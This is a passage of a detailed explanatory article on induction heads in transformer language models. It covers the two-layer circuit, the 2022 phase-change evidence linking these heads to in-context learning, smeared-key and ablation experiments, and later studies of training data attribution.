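# From two-layer transformers to large language models: what training dynamics show about induction heads

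## What is an induction head, and how does it work in a two-layer model?

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models such as GPT-3. It continues patterns by copying. If "Dursley" came after "Mr" earlier in a text and "Mr" appears again, an induction head raises the probability the model gives "Dursley" as the next word. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described these heads in 2021 in very small models, where they could follow the computation through the individual weights. In March 2022, they proposed that heads of the same kind are responsible for most of large models' ability to learn from the text they are given. Much of their evidence came from observing models during training. Researchers still disagree about how far an account based on two-layer models applies to a model with a hundred layers.

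The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a neural network, roughly as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. At each position it produces one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, measured in nats, so a lower loss means a better prediction. It is 0.69 nats when the probability is one half and zero when the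 model is certain of the correct token. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, which lets researchers go back and see what the model could do at each stage.

The transformer keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer reads from the vector and adds to it, and after the last layer an "unembedding" matrix converts it into logits.

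A standard layer consists of a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to that position and the earlier ones, then adds the weighted mix of their information to the residual stream. The MLP processes each position separately, using a non-linear function.

The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so it makes sense to study one head by itself or to remove it. In removing a head, which is called ablation, researchers set its output to zero or replace it with the head's output on unrelated text, then measure what the model can no longer do.

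### Two senses of in-context learning

"In-context learning" means that a model gets better at its task by using information in its input, without changing its weights. People use the term for two different things, and much of the later disagreement about induction heads depends on which one they mean.

The better-known sense is few-shot learning, which Brown and colleagues drew attention to in their 2020 paper on GPT-3. The prompt contains a few worked examples, such as English words with their French translations, and the model then does the next one. The broader sense, which goes back to work on scaling by Kaplan and colleagues, covers any improvement in prediction over the course of a text. Loss is lower on later tokens because the model has more preceding text to draw on.

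In their study of models in training, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues chose the broader sense. Their in-context learning score compares the average loss at the 500th token of a text with the average loss at the 50th. If the loss is 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token, the model has 0.4 nats of in-context learning. They say they picked the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but the 50th token comes late enough for the language and type of document to be clear, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token texts they used.

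This measure doesn't require anyone to decide which tasks count, but it lumps every kind of improvement together, a drawback that Olsson and colleagues also acknowledge. A model could score well by repeating names and phrases and still be poor at few-shot tasks. Some researchers now attribute few-shot ability to a different component, the function-vector head, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate.

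### What one layer of attention can do

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made the problem tractable by throwing most of it away. They trained "attention-only" transformers, which have no MLP layers, with zero, one or two layers. (GPT-3 has 96 layers, with MLPs.)

A transformer with zero layers can't move information between positions. It can only predict the next token from the current one, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

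With attention, two questions arise for every head: where does it attend, and what does it copy from there? Different weights settle the two questions. Write *xᵢ* for the residual stream at the current position and *xⱼ* for the residual stream at some earlier position. The head turns the first into a "query" and the second into a "key" and takes the dot product of the two:

score(i, j) = *xᵢ*ᵀ · W_QK · *xⱼ*

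A softmax over the available positions *j* converts the scores into attention weights. The matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key weights, and the path from the tokens through W_QK to the scores is the QK circuit. For each position *j*, the head adds W_OV · *xⱼ* to the current position, multiplied by the attention weight on *j*. The path through W_OV to the logits is the OV circuit. If we record the attention weights from a run and hold them fixed, the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of the tokens, which makes it feasible to read the weight matrices.

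In a one-layer model, each circuit reduces to a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier token. The OV table gives the effect of each attended token on each possible next token. A head therefore acts on triples of the form "A … B C", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. When A appears somewhere earlier and B is the current token, the head makes C more or less likely.

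Much of what these heads do is copying. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads had OV tables that mostly raised the probability of whichever token the head attended to. But the copying is crude, since the head relies on statistics from training about which tokens can plausibly follow which. The split into two tables also produces mistakes. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

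A head in a one-layer model can't do induction, because induction requires giving a token a high score based on the token before it. In the score formula, *xⱼ* contains the embedding of the token at position *j* and nothing about its neighbours, so the preceding token can't affect the key. For example, if a text starts "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr" again, the score between the second "Mr" and "Dursley" depends only on those two tokens and perhaps on their positions. Changing the first word to "Mrs" would leave that score the same, even though "Dursley" would no longer follow "Mr". Adding heads to the same layer doesn't help, because they all work from the same embeddings.

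One-layer models sometimes do something close to induction. Tokenizers often store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and then predict "alph". However, this works only for specific token pairs that the model learned during training.

### Two heads working on "Mr Dursley"

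A second layer removes the obstacle because its input *xⱼ* also contains the first layer's output at position *j*. The circuit needs one head in each layer.

The first head, a previous-token head, attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity into a spare part of the residual stream. "Dursley" is then labeled as following "Mr". The second head, the induction head, forms its query from the current token and its keys from these labels. It attends where the two match, and its OV circuit copies the token at that position.

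Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the later head builds its keys out of an earlier head's output. (In Q-composition the earlier output goes into the queries, and in V-composition into the information that the later head copies.) Suppose that the previous-token head attends perfectly, and write *eⱼ* for the embedding of the token at position *j*. Then the residual stream there is *eⱼ* + W_OV(prev) · *eⱼ₋₁*, and the score of the induction head has two parts:

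score(i, j) = *eᵢ*ᵀ · W_QK · *eⱼ* + *eᵢ*ᵀ · W_QK · W_OV(prev) · *eⱼ₋₁*

A one-layer model has only the first part. The second part compares the current token with the token *before* position *j*. If the matrix product in the middle gives high values when the two tokens are the same, the head will attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

A toy example with made-up numbers shows the whole computation. The vocabulary has three tokens, "Mr", "Dursley" and "left", and the text so far is "Mr Dursley left Mr". "Mr" is written as 1, 0, 0, "Dursley" as 0, 1, 0 and "left" as 0, 0, 1. Each position has six slots in its residual stream. The embedding fills the first three with the token at that position, and the previous-token head fills the last three with the token before it. The induction head takes its query from the first three slots at position 4, which hold 1, 0,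 0 for "Mr", and compares it with the last three slots at every position. A match scores 5 and anything else scores 0.

| Position | Token | Slots for the token itself | Slots for the token before | Score from position 4 | Attention from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | Dursley | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | left | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
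| 4 | Mr | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.007 |

Only position 2 has a matching label, and it gets 98% of the attention. The first "Mr", at position 1, gets almost none, although it is the same token as the current one, because attention depends on the label and no token came before position 1.

The OV circuit then reads the *first* three slots at the attended positions. Their attention-weighted average is about 0.013 for "Mr", 0.980 for "Dursley" and 0.007 for "left". If the head multiplies these values by 5 and adds them to the logits, and the rest of the model has no preference among the three tokens, "Dursley" gets a probability of about 98%. The loss on that token falls from 1.10 nats, the loss from guessing uniformly among the three, to about 0.02. If "Mr left" had also occurred earlier in the text, two positions would have matched and the head would have split its attention between them.

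In real models, the residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the "slots" are directions in that space. "Dursley" is usually several tokens, so the head helps predict the later pieces of the name once the first piece has appeared. When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the induction heads in these models attend to a special marker at the start of the text and add almost nothing.

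Unlike a table of skip-trigrams, the rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Nelson Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that it "looks a little more like abstract reasoning, or implementing an algorithm".

### Does a trained model really do this?

The toy version shows that the circuit could work. To find out whether training produces it, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head in a trained two-layer model reads from each first-layer head. For each pair, they multiplied the relevant weight matrices, compared the size of the product with the sizes of its factors, and subtracted the value that random matrices would give. One first-layer head stood out for its strong K-composition into several second-layer heads. It attended mainly to the previous token, with some attention to the current token and the one two places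 back.

On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the second-layer heads often attended to an earlier instance of the token that came next, for instance within "Dursley" and "Potters". A familiar paragraph is weak evidence, so a harder test used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right earlier tokens, even though knowledge of English doesn't help with random text.

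The weights gave a further check. A matrix that copies has positive eigenvalues, meaning that attending to some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The account requires copying in the OV circuit and matching in the K-composition term, and the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. The sign is evidence even though the researchers picked these heads for their strong K-composition, because strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues. But the eigenvalues are only a summary, since a matrix can have all positive ones and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them.

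A bug in the original analysis code hid some of the composition between heads. The corrected figure still shows the link between the induction heads and the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The circuit is therefore less minimal than it had seemed.

Others have since tried to measure how much the simple story explains. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His team trained two-layer attention-only transformers and reliably found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. Ablating a head raises the loss, and they measured how much of that increase disappears if they instead keep the head but replace its attention pattern with a hand-written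 one.

For the previous-token head, a pattern that always attends to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, a pattern that attends to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%. The induction heads also responded to longer matches, where the last two tokens have occurred together before, and adding these to the pattern recovered another 10%. The previous-token head therefore matches the account almost exactly, but even the extended pattern misses roughly a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributes. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, likewise found that some induction heads take into account which tokens came before the earlier match.

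A stricter test gives a lower figure. Scherlis replaced where the heads attend and left alone the question of where they get their information. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* deals with that second question, in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. It looks only at predictions after tokens for which induction tends to be useful. Feeding the two induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss on these predictions from 0.160 to 0.213. The experimenters then restored the correct text only along the paths that the simple account allows, and kept the unrelated text everywhere else:

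- Information to copy from the token embeddings alone: 90% of the lost performance came back.
- Keys from the previous-token head alone: 79%.
- Queries from the token embeddings alone: 51%.
- All three restrictions at once: 35%.

Most of the missing performance came from ordinary features of the first layer. Several first-layer heads attend to the current token or to other copies of it, which changes its representation in a predictable way that the induction heads use. Queries and keys also draw on the last three tokens, which fits with Scherlis's longer matches. Once the hypothesis allowed for these effects, recovery rose to 86%, or 91% in a less specific version. The two-head circuit therefore seems broadly right, but it doesn't fully describe what the trained heads compute, even in a model this small.

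### Defining the heads by what they do

Elhage and colleagues had used "induction head" for a cluster of behaviours and weight patterns that tended to occur together. That was good enough for models whose weights they could read. For the larger models in the 2022 study, Olsson and colleagues needed a definition that required no reading of weights, and they settled on two properties that a head must show on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

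- **Prefix matching.** The head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.
- **Copying.** The head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The prefix-matching test uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most common and the rarest ones, repeated four times after a start marker. The score is the average attention that a head gives to the positions that induction would pick. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well merely by attending to words that would plausibly come next in English. A separate copying score, from −1 to 1, measures how far the head favours the token it attends to over the others in the sequence. Neither score divides heads cleanly into two groups, but some heads score far above chance. In the small attention-only models, where eigenvalue measures are also available, the behavioural scores agree well with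 them.

The test is appealing partly because anyone can run it on a model they did not build. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied it to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidate induction heads, mostly in the middle and later layers.

But passing this test shows only that a head behaves like an induction head, and more than one circuit can produce that behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different circuit in GPT-2, which stores each token's position in the residual stream. In this circuit, an earlier head attends to a previous copy of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift that position forward by one and attends to the result. The definition also doesn't cover what else a head does on ordinary text. It can miss related heads that copy meanings instead of tokens, such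 as the "concept" heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, because random tokens have no shared meaning to copy.

It would be better to read the circuit directly out of a large model, as Elhage and colleagues did with a two-layer model, but this is difficult, mainly because of the MLP layers. They hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and because they are non-linear, one can no longer multiply the matrices along a path to get a table from tokens to tokens. Many attention heads also use the MLP layers' output, so one can understand less than the remaining third of the model from attention alone. Depth adds to the difficulty because the number of possible paths between heads grows quickly with each layer. Olsson and colleagues state that they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers.

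"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studies induction heads indirectly, using checkpoints saved during the training of models of many sizes to see when the heads appear and what else changes at the same time. The paper compares this to the way a neuroscientist learns about a brain region by following its development or studying patients with an injury there.

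## What changes during training when induction heads form?

Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, first noticed a bump in the training loss of a two-layer model. He looked at which tokens the model predicted better after the bump, and this led him to in-context learning. To find out whether other models go through the same change, Olsson and colleagues measured 34 transformers at many points during training.

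### The models and their checkpoints

Twelve of the 34 models are small, with one to six layers. Half of these are attention-only and half have MLPs. Six others are standard transformers with 13 million to 13 billion parameters that Anthropic also used for other projects. The rest are either versions of the small models trained on different data or models that test a change to the architecture. The researchers trained each model only once.

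Each small model trained for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens, or about ten billion tokens in total. The team saved the weights every 50 steps (about 50 million tokens), producing 200 checkpoints per model. The six larger models have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, because Anthropic mostly saved their weights each time the number of steps had doubled. The small models' training text came mainly from web pages and books, with about 10% Python code. No model saw the same training data twice, so the training loss always measures how well the model predicts new text.

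### From 10,000 texts to a few curves

Most of the measurements come from running every checkpoint on the same 10,000 texts and recording the loss on every token.

These losses give the in-context learning score at each checkpoint. The original paper defines the score as the loss at position 500 minus the loss at position 50, so a model that benefits from context gets a negative score, but it reports the results as positive amounts, such as 0.4 nats. Later papers use both sign conventions. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes a drop in the score as a model begins to learn in context, whereas *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reverses the subtraction and gets a rise. Under either convention, an improvement of 0.4 nats means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position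 500 as at position 50 (strictly, this is the ratio of the geometric means).

The score and the ordinary loss each reduce 10,000 texts to one number, which can hide differences between checkpoints. For example, a checkpoint that predicts names well and code badly may have the same loss as one with the opposite strengths. To keep such differences visible, Olsson and colleagues picked one token from each text and recorded every checkpoint's losses on those same 10,000 tokens. They call each checkpoint's list of losses a per-token loss vector.

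Each checkpoint then becomes a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Two checkpoints that make similar predictions lie close together, even if their weights are very different. To plot the points in two dimensions, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points differ most, then the direction at a right angle to it that captures the most remaining variation. On the resulting map, the successive checkpoints of one model form a path. One map shows 2,400 points from the twelve small models, and another shows the six larger models. Models also change in ways that neither direction captures, so a path that looks straight on the map may curve in the full space.

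The prefix-matching score comes from the test on repeated random tokens, not from the 10,000 texts. The researchers ran this test on every head at every checkpoint, averaging over ten sequences, to produce a curve of how much each head behaves like an induction head over training. They also used the weights to track whether the matrix connecting a head's keys to earlier previous-token heads has large positive eigenvalues.

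### The phase change

In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score jumps early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and then stays there for the rest of training. More than 75% of the final score appears during the jump, so a model that ends at 0.4 nats must start below 0.1. Unlike most abilities, in-context learning by this measure does not improve gradually and is not better in larger models.

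The jump doesn't seem to depend on the choice of positions 50 and 500. The researchers also plotted how much the loss falls for each percentage increase in the amount of preceding text, at every position and every checkpoint. Before the jump, the loss more or less stops improving around the 50th token, but afterwards it keeps improving well past that point.

Three other things happen in the same stretch:

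- Some heads' prefix-matching scores rise abruptly. These are the model's induction heads.
- The training loss has a bump. Normally the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, but here it falls faster again for a while before levelling off. The loss itself need not go up.
- On the map of predictions, the model's path turns sharply. Until then, the model had been moving in one direction, and from here on its predictions change in a different way.

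One-layer models can't form induction heads, and their score never rises much. Their loss curve has no bump, and their path doesn't turn. The small models with more layers follow nearly the same loss curve as the one-layer model until the phase change, then diverge from it.

Olsson and colleagues call the whole event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. They consider the bump in the loss curve especially significant because the loss is an average over many different tokens. Learning arithmetic, for example, changes that average far too little to see. They say the bump is the only part of training where the loss curve departs from its usual shape, although they also report an unexplained spike in one of the six-layer models.

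### "Dursleys" gets easier and "Mrs Potter" gets harder

The curves don't show which predictions change, so the researchers compared the probability of each token in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the differences were at tokens that occur several times in the passage.

These models split " The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage, into four tokens, the last of which is "leys". By the end of the phase change, the loss on "leys" has dropped steeply wherever the phrase appeared earlier in the passage.

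By contrast, the loss on "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter" goes up after the phase change. "Mrs" has occurred twice by then, followed both times by "Dursley", so the model now predicts "D", the first piece of "Dursley".

An induction head would produce both changes, but the second is better evidence. The model could get better at predicting "leys" by learning many other things, such as more about English surnames or which characters the passage is about. It's hard to see why these would make it worse at predicting a new name, whereas a rule that copies whatever followed the last "Mrs" would get the new name wrong.

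The researchers stress that one paragraph is only an anecdote, and the example can't show which circuit does the copying. But it makes it likely that copying from earlier in the text is a large part of what models learn during the phase change.

### When does it happen, and could the training schedule cause it?

Olsson and colleagues give two different ranges for when the phase change happens. In their main text, they give roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training for a large model. Later reviews such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeat that range. In the technical details for the small models, they give about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The two ranges barely overlap, and the researchers don't reconcile them.

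For most purposes this hardly matters, because both ranges are early and short. It matters for one of the checks, though. Developers change some training settings on a fixed schedule, and such a change could disturb the loss, the heads and the score all at once. The researchers say that the phase change doesn't line up with any scheduled change. For the small models, two scheduled changes come close to it:

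- The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. If the phase change runs from 1 to 3 billion tokens, this warm-up ends in the middle of it.
- Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero, was lower from about 5 billion tokens on. If the phase change runs from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the reduction comes right at its end.

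Whichever range is right, the phase change partly overlaps with changes in the schedule. There are better reasons than timing to rule out the schedule as the cause. Lowering the weight decay produced its own slight kink in the loss curves, at exactly the same step in every model, and this kink is easy to distinguish from the bump. The one-layer models also had the same schedule but no phase change, so the schedule can't be sufficient to produce one, though the warm-up could still affect when it starts.

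The training data could also be a common trigger. All models trained on the same dataset processed the same texts in the same order, so an unusual run of documents at around two billion tokens would have reached every small model at the same point in training. To check this, the team trained another set of small models on internet books alone. The phase change developed in the same way, so an unusual run of documents is unlikely to be the cause. No model was trained twice with a different random start, so it is still unknown how much the timing varies between runs.

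### One correlation, seen many times

Induction heads and the jump in the score arrive together in so many models that they are almost certainly connected in some way. But Olsson and colleagues rate this part of their evidence as only "medium" and "correlational", for both small and large models, and there are reasons to agree with them.

Three of the four changes are related measurements of the model's predictions, so they are not independent evidence. The loss curve is the average of the per-token loss vector, the map shows the same vector reduced to two dimensions, and the in-context learning score comes from the same runs on the same texts. Any big change in a model's predictions is likely to show up in all three. Only the prefix-matching score is a separate measurement. The researchers also marked the window on their graphs where the in-context learning score changed fastest, so the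 score's rapid change there is a result of how they chose the window. They found that the heads form when the predictions shift, and that this holds for model after model.

How precisely we can tell whether the two coincide depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. The small models have one every 50 million tokens, which leaves little doubt about the broad timing. The timing is much less certain in the larger models. For the four of them with up to 16 layers, the relevant checkpoints come at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. Changes that happened at different times between two consecutive checkpoints would look simultaneous.

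Closer observation shows that the changes happen in sequence. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* reports that in a small language model, previous-token heads start to develop about 6,500 steps into training. Prefix matching and in-context learning improve only in the next stage, between 8,500 and 17,000 steps. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) found that separate induction heads in one model can also form several thousand steps apart. What looks like one event can therefore be several smaller ones, although the in-context learning score still improves when the induction heads form, not when the earlier previous-token heads do.

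### What is the score measuring?

It's also unclear exactly what improves when the score jumps. If repetition is common enough in ordinary text, copying alone could account for most of the improvement.

Şahin and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a one-billion-parameter model normally, then recomputed the score without the cases where copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair of tokens would give the right answer at position 50 or 500. The sudden jump disappeared. They also found that 31.7% of all tokens in their training text complete a pair that has already occurred in the same stretch of text, which makes it less surprising that one simple circuit can change the shape of the whole loss curve. Their main results come from a single training run, but two further runs showed similar trends.

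I take this result to cut both ways for the 2022 argument.

It strengthens the link between induction heads and the score, since heads that copy repeated text should appear just when a model gets better at predicting repeated text. But it also makes the score weaker evidence of any richer in-context learning, such as working out a task from examples.

The in-context learning score stays flat after the phase change, but it is the difference between two losses that both keep falling. A constant score therefore doesn't show that in-context learning is finished, or that whatever produced it at the phase change still produces it at the end of training. Suppose the loss at position 50 falls from 3.4 nats just after the phase change to 2.4 nats much later, while the loss at position 500 falls from 3.0 to 2.0. The score is 0.4 nats both times, but the typical probability of the correct token at position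 500 has risen from about 5% to about 14%.

The 0.4 nats are probably harder to gain late in training, because a model can reduce its loss a lot with simple tricks early on and has used most of them by the end. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggest that additional mechanisms may account for part of the score later, even though the score stays constant. They say they can't explain why the growing ability and the growing difficulty should balance so closely. For the same reason, they think their case is stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the finished model.

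Later work has found changes of this kind after induction heads first appear. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters and compared the heads that passed an induction test early in training with those that passed it at the end. Only about a third of the heads that passed at either point passed at both. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024), the training loss settles after 5 billion tokens, but accuracy at copying from the context jumps only at about 15 billion. Neither result explains the 0.4 nats in Anthropic's models, but both make it risky to infer from a flat score that nothing inside the model is changing.

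### A shared cause

Even a perfect match in timing would allow another explanation, which Olsson and colleagues raise themselves. During the phase change, a model may learn a more general ability to make its layers work together. An induction head needs this ability because it has to read what a previous-token head has written into the residual stream, but other mechanisms need it too. A later head could form its query from an earlier head's output, or combine information that several earlier heads have gathered. Some of these mechanisms might also help the model predict tokens late in a text.

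If so, induction heads and better in-context learning would appear together because both need the same thing to develop first. The graphs would look the same even if the heads contributed only part of the improvement. The results from one-layer models don't show which explanation is right. These models lack induction heads and every other mechanism that needs two layers of attention, so both explanations predict that they won't go through the phase change.

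The alternative is less plausible in a two-layer attention-only model, where little else could be responsible. The only rival the researchers could think of was plain copying heads, but one-layer models have those too and don't improve comparably. The alternative is more plausible in a model with dozens of layers, many more heads and MLPs, because it has far more room for other mechanisms. The checkpoints for such models are also sparse.

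The *Harry Potter* tokens give some support to induction, since a general ability to combine layers wouldn't by itself lead a model to predict "Dursley" after "Mrs". But there are only a handful of these tokens, and copying could easily develop alongside other things. More graphs of the same sort wouldn't separate the two explanations. Separating them requires an intervention, such as altering the architecture so that a single layer can do induction, or removing the induction heads from a trained model and measuring how much of the score is lost.

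## Do induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning?

Researchers have tried to answer this by changing the architecture, removing heads from trained models, and altering the training data or objective. The results agree fairly well about the in-context learning score but much less about few-shot learning.

### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues made induction possible in a single layer with a small change to the attention heads, which they call "smeared keys". Each head *h* gets one extra trainable number, *αʰ*, and blends the key at each position with the key at the position before:

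new *kⱼʰ* = σ(*αʰ*) · *kⱼʰ* + (1 − σ(*αʰ*)) · *kⱼ₋₁ʰ*

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If σ(*αʰ*) is 1, the head is an ordinary one. If it is close to 0, the head finds each token by what came before it. (The first token in a text keeps its own key.)

In a one-layer attention-only model, the attention score then has two parts:

score(i, j) = σ(*α*) · *eᵢ*ᵀ · W_QK · *eⱼ* + (1 − σ(*α*)) · *eᵢ*ᵀ · W_QK · *eⱼ₋₁*

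The second part does the matching that usually requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose a match is worth 10 points, σ(*α*) is 0.1, and the model has just reached another "Mr" in a text that contains "Mr Dursley". "Dursley" scores 9 because it follows "Mr", while the earlier "Mr" scores 1. After the softmax, "Dursley" gets about 3,000 times as much attention as the earlier "Mr". Smearing changes only the keys, so the head still copies "Dursley" rather than a mixture of the two tokens.

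If induction is the main source of the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction is only one of several large contributors, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues trained each smeared-key model alongside an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys. The one-layer model with smeared keys gained in-context learning, and the two-layer model gained it earlier than the two-layer model with ordinary keys. They state the second result for "two-layer and larger models" in their main text, but according to their technical details they trained smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

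The one-layer result is evidence against the idea that the jump comes from a general ability to make layers work together, because a one-layer model has no layers to coordinate and still improved. Smearing also does nothing to help two layers work together, so such an ability would not obviously explain why the two-layer model improved earlier.

The experiment shows that induction is enough to produce a large gain in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues call it the "minimal mechanism" for this gain, and they rate the evidence as "medium" for small models and "weak" for large ones. A mechanism that suffices in a one-layer model needn't be the one that a 40-layer model relies on, or the only one. Smearing may also do slightly more than enable induction, because keys that include the previous token could help a head recognise particular two-word phrases.

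*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a dedicated copying head to models with 1.7 billion parameters. On random sequences of 128 tokens, these models have 4 induction heads in the rest of the network, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they copy better. So a model can copy well with few induction heads if it has another way to copy. Induction heads seem to form because copying helps the model predict text, and fewer form when another component already does the copying.

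### Removing heads from small models

The smeared-key experiment shows what induction can do in an altered model. To find out what an ordinary model relies on, Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time and measured the effect. They ran more than 50,000 of these ablations, covering every saved checkpoint of the small models.

Researchers can ablate a head in two ways, which measure different effects. In a full ablation, they replace the head's output with zeros and let everything downstream change in response. Later heads may then attend to different tokens, because their queries and keys depended on the missing output. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first run the intact model and record where every head attends. They then run it again without the head's output, but force all the other heads to attend where they did before, so only the information that later heads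 copy can change.

The previous-token head mainly provides the information that the induction head uses to attend to the right place, so fully ablating it would break the induction head too. A pattern-preserving ablation leaves the induction head's attention unchanged, so the previous-token head can appear almost useless. The main results use the pattern-preserving method, so they measure the contribution of the heads that deliver the copied token but largely miss that of the heads that help find it.

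In the small attention-only models, induction heads account for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads *increases* the score. This can happen even when the model gets worse at predicting both early and late tokens, because the score is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss by 0.10 nats at the 50th token but by only 0.06 at the 500th, because the model can recover some of the later tokens by copying them from earlier in the text. The score then rises by 0.04.

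A second measure avoids this problem by looking at individual predictions. The researchers compared how a model's per-token losses changed over the phase change with how they changed when a head was removed. Removing an induction head had roughly the opposite effect to the phase change, so it was partly like returning the model to an earlier point in training. This is better evidence than a fall in the score, because a damaged model could score lower for many reasons but would be unlikely to get worse at the same predictions that had just improved.

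Attention-only models are particularly easy to interpret here because, apart from a final rescaling, their logits are the sum of contributions from the heads and a direct contribution from the current token's embedding. The direct contribution doesn't depend on earlier tokens, so any in-context learning must come from the heads. If the attention patterns are held fixed, removing a head is the same as subtracting every term that passes through it.

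Because MLP layers are non-linear, removing a head from a model that has them can overestimate or underestimate the head's importance. Removing a head that did nothing useful for the task might still push an MLP layer's inputs outside their usual range and disrupt the layer, making the head look more important than it is. Or an MLP layer might use two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

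Redundant heads cause a similar problem even without MLPs. Transformers rescale the residual stream before turning it into logits, so if two heads both promote "Dursley" and one is removed, the rescaling can amplify the other's contribution and hide part of the effect. Removing one head therefore measures only its effect while all the others are still there.

Olsson and colleagues also list three unexplained results from the small models that don't fit the account. The six-layer attention-only model develops a head late in training that isn't an induction head, but removing it also looks like reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head has the opposite effect on the score from removing the others. In the four-layer model with MLPs, no head stands out as clearly as in the other models.

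They conclude that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but that the evidence for small models with MLPs is only suggestive. They did no ablations on their larger models, partly because of the computation required. A bigger model has more heads to remove, and each test takes more computation, so a complete set of ablations for a model 1,000 times larger would take about 10,000 times as much. Others have since removed induction heads from models with billions of parameters.

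### Deleting and repeating training texts

Ablation shows what a model uses at a given checkpoint, but reveals little about how the model came to use it. If the formation of induction heads produces the jump in in-context learning, then speeding up or slowing down their formation should make the jump come earlier or later. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to change the speed of formation by finding the training texts that build a particular head, then deleting or repeating them.

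They worked with Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and settings are public, and retrained the four smallest, which have 14 to 160 million parameters. To choose the texts, they used influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The usual version asks about the loss of the whole model. Chen and colleagues restricted it to the weights of one head:

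influence(*z*) = −∇*f* ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the correct token on artificial repeated sequences, and *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on training text *z*. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the head's weights increases a quantity fastest. *H* describes how the training loss curves as those weights change, and the researchers approximate it because computing it exactly would take far too much computation. Training on *z* moves the weights against ∇*L*(*z*), so a positive result means that training on this text should make the head copy better.

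For the 14-million-parameter model, they scored about a million texts from training steps 1,000 to 1,999, when its main induction head forms. The top-scoring texts were very repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings of meaningless repeated characters. They then retrained the model, either ignoring the top 100,000 texts or adding a second copy of each. They did much the same for the other three models.

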